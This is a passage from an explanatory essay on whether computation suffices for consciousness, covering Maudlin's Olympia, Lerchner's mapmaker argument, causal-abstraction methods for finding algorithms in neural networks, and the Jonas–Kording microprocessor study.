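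Shagrir thinks the extra minds would be deluded and have no effect on anything. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the right computation is enough for a mind. The case is strange but not contradictory, since neither mind has to know about the other's experiences. Shagrir admits he has no proof that such gates could make up a mind's automaton, because nobody knows what that automaton would be. Computationalists can accept the extra minds, as Chalmers does, but then they can no longer assume that each brain has one mind.

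### Olympia

In his 1989 objection about blocked connections, Tim Maudlin uses two imaginary machines to argue against the requirement about what a system would have done.

Suppose running a certain program on a certain input is enough for some experience. The first machine, Klara, runs the program using water troughs as its tape, where a full trough is 1 and an empty one is 0. Someone records every change Klara makes during the run. The second machine, Olympia, has an arm that moves along a row of troughs, arranged in the order of the recorded run, and makes each change in turn. Olympia would make the same changes whatever the input was, so it doesn't implement the program. Maudlin then attaches spare copies of Klara, which take over if a trough isn't in the expected state. The enlarged Olympia responds correctly to every input, so it does implement the program, but on the recorded input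 none of the spare copies moves. If we jam the links to them, Olympia stops implementing the program, even though exactly the same things happen during the run.

The desk lamp is a smaller example. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, a parity lamp goes on, stays on, goes off and comes back on. A timer could produce the same sequence without responding to the button. Suppose we add a spare push-button switch that takes over as soon as the presses depart from 1, 0, 1, 1. With both parts in place, the lamp implements the parity machine for any four inputs. If we cut the wire to the spare switch, it no longer does. But if the presses are 1, 0, 1, 1, the lamp shines in exactly the same way whether or not the wire is cut.

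Maudlin assumes that an experience depends only on the physical activity during it. Olympia goes through the same activity whether the links are open or jammed, so it has the experience in both cases or in neither. It runs the program in only one of them, so running the program can't determine whether it has the experience.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from the philosopher Colin Klein that supports Maudlin's assumption. Anaesthetics presumably work by blocking neurons that would otherwise have fired, so blocking only neurons that would have stayed silent anyway shouldn't put anyone to sleep.

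Some theorists reject the assumption. Integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on a system's causal structure, holds that inactive parts matter to consciousness. Campero and colleagues also note that a zero in a neural network carries information, as does an artificial neuron that doesn't fire. That is true when neighbouring neurons respond to the silence, but it is harder to apply to Olympia's spare copies, because the arm moves the same way whether or not they are connected. If experience depends on unused possibilities, we need an explanation of how.

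Klein tried to keep both computation and Maudlin's assumption. In 2008 he proposed that whether a run is a computation depends on the dispositions of the parts that are active in it. A system could then run a program for some inputs without being able to run it for all, and spare machinery would be irrelevant. By this standard, an ordinary lamp computes parity because its switch responds to each press. The timer doesn't seem to, with or without a spare switch, because nothing active in it responds to the presses. Gary Bartlett argued in 2012 that Klein's solution fails. It is hard to loosen the requirement enough to make spare parts irrelevant without again counting rocks as computing. Unless computationalists find a way to do this, they must say that jamming a link in a part of the machine that was never going to move can remove an experience.

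### The mapmaker argument

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a Google DeepMind paper, Lerchner (2026) uses indeterminacy to make a more ambitious argument, that computation can't produce an experiencing mind because it presupposes one.

Lerchner starts from the commuting square. A transistor may settle at 5 volts on its own, which he calls discretisation. But an agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, must also treat a range of slightly different voltages as one symbol from a finite set, which he calls alphabetisation. In his view, the abstract states are the mapmaker's concepts, and an agent can form a concept such as red only by extracting what many experiences of red have in common. He therefore argues that experience comes before concepts and concepts come before computation, and that computationalists have this order backwards.

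To show that a device's physics does not determine which computation it performs, Lerchner describes a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on how we interpret the voltages, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. He also holds that a symbol's content has no effects. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch in the same way if the symbol meant nothing.

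Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept the point about the melody but deny that it extends to all computation. Unlike a label, a grouping of states can be wrong about a device, because it predicts what will happen if we change one of those states, and the prediction may fail. This argument builds on Chalmers's point that a single run doesn't determine which automaton a system implements. Ma and Kanai compare a computation to a triangle, whose angles stay the same when we rename or rotate the axes we need to describe it.

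The comparison also answers Bishop and Nasuto, who defend Lerchner by arguing that a computation that can run on different hardware is an abstract type, and that someone has to identify which systems belong to it. But a system can belong to a type before anyone identifies it as a member, just as some rocks were triangular before geometry existed.

Shagrir's gates are a harder test. Both groupings correctly predict how the gates respond to every change of input, so experiments would not refute either one. This counts against the idea that a device has a single computation, but it doesn't help Lerchner much, because both sets of predictions would be true even if nobody had made them. Ma and Kanai want the system's own dynamics to select the right level of detail, and one measure they mention is effective information. For a gate, this is the number of bits of information the output carries about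 the inputs when we set them at random, with every combination equally likely. Gate P has about 0.99 bits when described with three levels and about 0.81 when described as either AND or OR, so this measure selects the three-level description. Other measures may select other descriptions, however, and Ma and Kanai concede that theory has to guide the choice of measure and of the system's boundaries.

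Lerchner's claim about content is too strong for his purposes, because it applies equally to brains. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, whatever its firing means. If thoughts can still have effects in a brain, then the fact that logic gates work by voltages doesn't show that thoughts have no effects in a machine.

His account of concepts raises another doubt. *Computation enables action*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the mapmaker may itself be a process in the brain that other hardware could also carry out. It also quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that treating experience as a requirement for having concepts "risks deciding the issue by definition". Computationalists also don't have to accept that abstract states are concepts. The parity machine's Even is a place in a table, and the lamp moves between the corresponding states whether or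 not anyone has the concept of an even number.

Lerchner also observes that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. Ma and Kanai reply that making glucose requires particular chemistry, and that experience may or may not. A simulated calculator does perform addition, so the photosynthesis example would settle the matter only if we already knew that experience is more like glucose than like addition.

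### Computationalism and digital machines

Someone can reject computationalism without denying that computers could be conscious. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections by which of these claims they challenge, and by whether they concern a system's input-output behaviour, its algorithm or its physical make-up.

| What the objection threatens | Objections |
|---|---|
| Computationalism, while leaving conscious digital machines possible | computer architecture; physical time; triviality and unused possibilities; life as fundamental; quantum properties |
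| Conscious digital machines in practice | computations too hard to run; doubts about representation; biological complexity |
| Conscious digital machines in principle | Gödel's theorem; chaotic dynamics; analogue processing; integrated information; splitting a computer in two; electromagnetic fields |

Maudlin's argument is in the top row. If it succeeds, experience depends on something besides computation, but a digital computer might also have whatever else is needed. By contrast, someone who raises the objection from analogue processing can hold that the brain is conscious because of its computations, but that these are essentially analogue, so a digital machine could only approximate them. This person is a computationalist who denies that digital machines can be conscious, but might still expect experience in an analogue chip.

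An objection's row can depend on the details. If consciousness requires quantum computation, whether digital machines can be conscious depends on whether we count quantum computers as digital. Even the objection from physical time may only call for a better definition of computation. Standard definitions count steps but ignore how long they take, so they don't determine what happens to an experience if someone pauses the computer for a thousand years. A computationalist could make timing part of the computation.

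Lerchner's paper appeared after this classification and doesn't fit easily into one row. Its premises are about computation, but it concludes that digital architectures can't become beings with moral claims on us. It also allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. If so, showing that a program doesn't make a chip conscious doesn't rule out that the chip's physical constitution does. To exclude digital machines, Lerchner would need to say which physical processes experience requires and show that chips lack them. He presents his argument as having the advantage of needing no complete theory of consciousness.

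## Finding an algorithm in a neural network, and finding too many

Nobody can measure every neuron in a working brain, so arguments about what a brain computes often rely on rocks, lamps and imaginary gates. Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test. Such a network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually applies one more simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. An automatic training process sets the weights through many small corrections. No programmer writes the algorithm, so researchers who want to know how a trained network solves a task have to look for one afterwards, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

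*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that researchers can record and change any activation in such a network, limited only by computing power. Cognitive scientists would like the same access to brains. If complete measurements were enough to determine which computation a system performs, they should be enough for these networks.

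### Intervening before and after the mapping

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their definition of implementation on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. Their main example comes from a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. A pair of circles and a pair of stars do, because the objects match within each pair. A circle with a square and a star with a moon also do, because neither pair matches. A pair of circles and a star with a moon do not, because only the circles match.

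A circuit of three equality gates solves a small version of this task. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1.

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and lets everything else run as usual. If we fix B₂ at 1, it stops responding to A₃ and A₄, but C still responds to B₂.

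Let *L* be the detailed system, such as a network, and *H* the simpler algorithm. Let *i* be an intervention on *L*, and ω(*i*) the corresponding intervention on *H*. Run gives the values that all the variables take when a model runs, and τ maps the values in *L* to values in *H*. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system if

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. This is the commuting square again, but it now covers what would happen if we forced some of the parts into other states. Chalmers wanted combinatorial-state automata to capture the same kind of dependence.

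In the simplest case, each algorithm variable has its own group of network variables, and the map leaves some network variables unused. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the underlying theory, proves that any such alignment amounts to three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

### A network with three gates inside

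Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a small network that contains the three-gate circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The activations in the first hidden layer are

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

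If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, one of these neurons is at 1 and the other at 0. Write *a* for *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and *b* for *h*₃ + *h*₄, which does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output neuron gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

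*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

An output of 0 means "same relation", and a positive output means "different relations".

| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | same relation |
| matches | differs | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |
| differs | matches | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |
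| differs | differs | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | same relation |

The minus signs are essential, because with +0.99 the last row would give 1.98 and the network would answer wrongly. The network could do without these two terms if the inputs were always 0 or 1, but they help with other numbers. For the pairs 5, 2 and 4, 3, the differences are 3 and 1, so |*a* − *b*| is 2. With that term alone, the network would answer "different relations", although neither pair matches. Subtracting 3.96 brings the sum below zero and corrects the answer.

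To find the circuit, we ignore the second hidden layer and merge *h*₁ and *h*₂ into B₁, which is 1 if they are equal. We merge *h*₃ and *h*₄ into B₂ in the same way. C is 1 if the output is 0. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₂ is 0 and the network outputs 0.01. If we fix B₂ at 1 in the circuit, C changes to 1. The corresponding intervention on the network sets *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0, the values they have when the second pair matches, and the output changes to 0. The circuit and the network give the same result, both here and for the other combinations.

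They disagree if we set both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 1. These activations are equal, so B₁ should be 1, but the rest of the network treats their sum of 2 as a large difference. No input could produce this state, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ can't both be positive. The definition allows a mapping to omit such states, much as the lamp's mapping omitted broken lamps. In practice, researchers often use only activations that the network produces on some input. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input but give some neurons the activations those neurons would have on a different, source input.

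### Why rotation helps

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. It has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. Two inputs of 1 give 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and no other inputs give more than 1.28, so the network is always right. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the layer rotates the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees.

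To test whether this network has separate variables for its two inputs, suppose *h*₁ stands for the first input. We take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, and replace the base's *h*₁ with the source's. This should have the same effect as changing the first input to 1, so the network should output "true". But the sum is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The swap fails because both inputs affect *h*₁.

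The intervention succeeds if we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees. The base's activations become (0, 1), and replacing the first coordinate with the source's, which is 1, gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again produces activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". The variables lie along axes rotated 20 degrees from those of the individual neurons.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Without the rotation, only the pair just described fails, so the IIA for the first input is 15/16, or about 94%, even though the alignment is wrong. With the rotation, it is 100%.

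The rotation re-describes the network's activations without changing the network. A function that does this is called an alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm if, after some reversible re-description, the algorithm's variables match separate groups of the system's variables. They leave open which re-descriptions to allow, and that choice greatly affects which algorithms a system counts as implementing.

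### Learning the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed a method that learns it, distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated dimensions each of the algorithm's variables should have.
2. Pick a base input and one or more source inputs, and work out what the algorithm would output after the swap.
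3. Run the network on the same inputs, rotate the layer's activations, swap the dimensions for the chosen variable, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the two outputs, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times, while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as separate subspaces, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a remainder for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

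Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network that had learned the matching-pairs task perfectly, including for objects absent from its training. They compared three algorithms. The first works out both relations before answering, the second works out only the relation in the first pair, and the third only stores the first object. The table gives the best IIA for a network with 16 neurons in each layer and eight rotated dimensions for each variable. Guessing would score about 0.50.

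| The algorithm's inner variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| relation in the first pair | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The network thus seems to compute both relations in its first layer. A search through groups of neurons without any rotation reached only 0.60 there, so it would have missed this. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions for the relation stored the objects themselves. That test scored about 0.51, so they found no sign that the dimensions did.

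The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model. The researchers used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" for "car". Their method found a part of one layer that aligned perfectly with a variable for whether one word implies the other. But this part split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them, and the alignment with the relation was perfect only because the words determine it.

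Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied the method to networks with random weights, which answered no better than chance. The IIA also stayed at chance in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. They took the results for small networks as a sign that the method can't create new behaviour, but the results for large networks cast some doubt on this.

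### Any algorithm in any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if an alignment map can be any reversible function on a layer's activations, not just a rotation. Their Theorem 1 says that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list all the inputs, though the list may be endless. This is true of strings of text.
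2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These are not hard to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and their activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

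The theorem covers interchange interventions, which only use values that some input could produce. The argument for it is roughly as follows. By the second assumption, the activations in a layer identify the input, so the alignment map can label each pattern of activations with the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. An intervention then combines values from different inputs, and the map has to turn the combination back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the output that the algorithm predicts, so the map can choose those.

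Chalmers's input memory worked in a similar way. Combinatorial-state automata were meant to block it by requiring a distinct region for each component, but an unrestricted alignment map can bypass this requirement by spreading each variable across a whole layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It applies to fewer systems, since a rock doesn't solve the task, but it holds under a definition that includes interventions.

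They give a small example of what a permissive map can do. A circuit has two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step. The output C copies D₂, and D₁ has no effect on anything. We can describe this circuit as checking each pair for a match and then comparing the results, even though it doesn't seem to work that way. To do this, we let B₁ be D₁ and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂. If the first pair matches and the answer is "same relation", the second pair must match too, so B₂ should be 1, and it is. B₂ is also correct in the other cases. No information is lost, since we can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂.

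Under this description, the circuit implements the three equality gates, but the interventions are odd. To fix B₁ at 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. The circuit then gives exactly the output that the three gates would, even though D₁ was not connected to the answer in the original circuit.

### Algorithms in networks that can't do the task

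Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They used three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, linear maps such as rotations, and non-linear maps implemented as small reversible neural networks.

On the matching-pairs task, linear maps gave much the same pattern as before, with a high IIA in the first layer and a much lower one in the third. With non-linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm with both relations was nearly perfect in every layer. So the earlier conclusion that the network computes the relations in its first layer depended on allowing only rotations. But the IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the activations do seem to contain the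 object's identity.

They then tested an untrained network with random weights. It does not solve the task, so the theorem does not apply, yet the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a text in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses this to choose the name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters (roughly, adjustable weights) had learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million had not.

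Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size. For models with random weights, the IIA was 100%. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become so similar across inputs that the map could not easily distinguish the inputs.

A network that can't do the task can appear to contain an algorithm for it because the activations pass through the map during these tests. The map can learn to work out the answer itself and then set the activations so that the network outputs it. Sutter and colleagues note that even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that those maps partly learn the task too. Aaronson raised the same problem about the chess-playing waterfall.

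These results are worse for computationalists than the theorem. The theorem required a network with the right behaviour, but here an algorithm fits a network that behaves no differently from one with random weights. The score alone evidently can't make it true that a system performs a computation.

### One small network, thousands of readings

The problem can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1). With only two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation of certain kinds.

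Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates by choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

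A further example, with the same layer sizes, makes it possible to see where the readings come from. The activation of one neuron in its second hidden layer depends on the inputs as follows:

| Inputs | Activation | If 1 starts at 0.151 | If 1 starts at 0.397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| different | below 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| both 0 | between 0.151 and 0.397 | 1 | 0 |
| both 1 | above 0.397 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron represents whether the inputs are equal if we use the lower boundary, and whether both are 1 if we use the higher one. This trained network has the same feature as Shagrir's gates, three levels that we can group in two ways, although nobody designed it to.

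Other readings differ only in cases that never occur. One neuron receives signals from a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1, and from a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both are 0. The NAND gate can't give 0 while the NOR gate gives 1. The neuron can be read as an OR gate or as a gate that copies the NAND signal, because the two would differ only in that case. Forcing the signals into that impossible combination might show which reading is better. The search for readings included no interventions, so the figure of 45,543 comes from a weaker test than the figure of 159.

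Even the 159 mappings may overstate how much the explanations disagree. In the network from the table, one formula uses "A or B" and "not both A and B", while another uses "neither A nor B" and "both A and B". Both formulas map to the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. Other differences are real, though. Two separate neurons served equally well as "A or B", so a perfect IIA didn't show where the network stores that variable.

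Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. A full count for a language model is infeasible, so it remains possible that large models have fewer explanations, but nobody has shown why they would.

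### Allowing only linear maps

One response is to allow only linear alignment maps, which blocks Theorem 1. This restriction applies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store variables along straight directions in activation space. It has some support. Each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, so the next layer can easily read a variable stored this way. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to show skill at the name task around training step 3,000. A complex non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every step, even before training, while the IIA for linear maps rose roughly with the model's skill and came close to 100% only at the end.

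This makes linear maps look like the better guide. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Relying on linear maps also risks circularity, because researchers who want to discover how a network stores information can't begin by assuming that it does so linearly.

Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so the symbols formed layers like an onion's, and no linear map could separate them. The three researchers knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so the restriction to linear maps may be reasonable for those models but wrong for others.

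Even where it is reasonable to allow only linear maps, the restriction doesn't narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues matched gates to the XOR network's neurons without rotation and still found 159 mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps of limited size to compare how different networks work, but notes that the alignment between two given models is generally not unique. Linear maps mainly stop researchers from finding algorithms in networks that can't run them.

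### Testing an algorithm on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep a permissive definition of implementation and ask which of the implemented algorithms explain the system well. They think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested situations.

Suppose a child can do the matching-pairs task when the first pair is shapes and the second is faces, and we think the child uses the three-gate algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows. We would have less reason to expect success from a child who worked like the circuit with D₁ and D₂, since that child would have no separate comparison of the second pair to reuse. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the child had no general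 comparison of "same" and "different".

Researchers can test networks in the same way. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on texts with some names and tested it on texts with other names. The IIA was low, so the map had fitted particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues used linear maps to predict how language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. One task is to determine whether a price falls between two amounts, and the new versions use other currencies. Models tended to succeed when they had correctly matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

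This test also helps us interpret errors. Imagine a network that follows the three-gate algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm with this exception written into it would fit the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm fits slightly worse, but it can be more useful because it lets us say that the network has *misrepresented* the pair, and it may better predict what the network will do after further training.

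The result of a prediction test depends on which inputs count as new. In the main experiments, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps generalised to unseen examples of the same kind and failed only when the names were changed. The XOR network is a harder case because it has only four possible inputs. Once we have tried them all, the only thing left to predict is how the network would respond to noise, damage or more training. Prediction can rule out algorithms that fit by accident, but it can't distinguish between two that would always make the same predictions.

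It also helps computationalists less than it helps engineers. What a system would do with a new input doesn't depend on an observer, but Geiger, Harding and Icard say that whether an explanation is *good* depends partly on the goals and background of the people who want it. A computationalist needs to know which algorithms a system runs, and under the permissive definition it runs far too many.

### Accepting several explanations

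Researchers could also stop expecting one right answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an algorithm lets engineers predict and control a network, they may not care that another would do so equally well. Theorem 1 then looks less alarming. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest treating its proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm, though the recipe might be impossible to follow in practice.

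Researchers who want a unique explanation could require more than a high IIA. Méloux and colleagues found that adding a simplicity condition did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that a single additional neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states and to justify leaving any part out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a model and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the model represents each variable. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, for example, neither variable is B₂ on its own. Requiring each variable to match its own group of parts would reject that case, unless someone re-described the parts first.

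*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. It also reports calls for claims that experiments could refute. The experiments on untrained models suggest one simple way to test such claims, which is to apply the same method to a network with random weights and distrust any algorithm that fits that network equally well.

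People who want to predict or repair a network can easily accept several explanations of it. This is harder for computationalists, because on their view every algorithm the network really implements counts. They could shorten the list by allowing only linear maps, but they would have to explain why a mind should depend on variables lying along straight lines. The best available reason is that the rest of the network can use such variables directly. That is a fact about the network rather than its observers, but it concerns how easily one part can use information from another, and some networks evidently use variables that are not linear.

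## Matching brain activity to computations and to what people report

Unlike a network trained on XOR, a person can report what they are thinking. Suppose someone in a brain scanner says, "I'm imagining a dog." To link this report to brain activity, a researcher has to make two inferences. The first is from the report to a psychological state, and it fails if the person is mistaken or is only saying what the experimenter wants to hear. The second is from the psychological state to neural activity, and it fails if the researcher picks out activity that merely accompanies the imagining, such as the brain's response to seeing the word "dog" on a screen a few seconds earlier.

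*Falsification and consciousness* explains that tests of theories of consciousness have the same structure. A theory predicts from brain data what a person is experiencing. The experimenter can't observe the experience, so they have to infer it separately, usually from a report. If the prediction and the report disagree, either could be wrong.

### A chip with a known design

Suppose the report is accurate, and we want to know which computation the brain is performing. It is hard to judge how well neuroscientists' methods identify that computation, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore applied the methods to a chip that engineers understand completely.

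The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's video game console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, the switches in its circuits, are connected. A simulation built from this work gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them like three behaviours of an animal.

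A student of electrical engineering would know what to look for in a processor. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an adder, and then fetches the next instruction. The adder consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in its "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Damaging any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. These 186 belong to simple circuits such as adders and aren't specialised for any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors. If *Donkey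 Kong* were the only one of the three that had to carry a digit while starting up, a fault in the carrying circuit would stop only *Donkey Kong*, although a fourth game might need the same circuit.

Another standard method is to look for neurons whose firing rate depends on some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and compared the firing rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five, and know from the chip's design that none of them is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

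Complete knowledge of the wiring didn't solve the problem either. A program that sorts transistors by their connections found several types in one region of the chip, though physically there is only one type. Some of its groups did match real roles, such as storing a bit. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which treats region X as influencing region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y. This method correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

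Finally, they summarised the whole chip's activity as a mixture of six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording point out several limits of their experiment. Brains differ from processors in many ways, and newer methods might do better than the established ones they used. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each. They also didn't make the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, which would have made the effects of damage easier to interpret. But they had complete data from a system with no randomness and far fewer parts than a brain, and the methods didn't reveal the cycle of instructions. More data alone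 is unlikely to reveal what a brain computes.

They add that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that the chip contained any. Tests of causal abstraction also start from a hypothesis, but in neural networks they often confirm many hypotheses at once.

### How decoding works

Brain decoding aims, more modestly, to tell from neural activity what someone is seeing or imagining. Researchers record the activity while a person looks at many pictures, and fit a statistical model that predicts from the activity what each picture shows. They then apply the model to new recordings. Most recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain.

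*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on decoding mental images, describes a study by Reddy and colleagues that used four kinds of object. Their model correctly identified the kind of object 67% of the time when a person was looking at it and 50% of the time when a person was imagining it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model trained only on seeing was also right about half the time for imagining, and vice versa.

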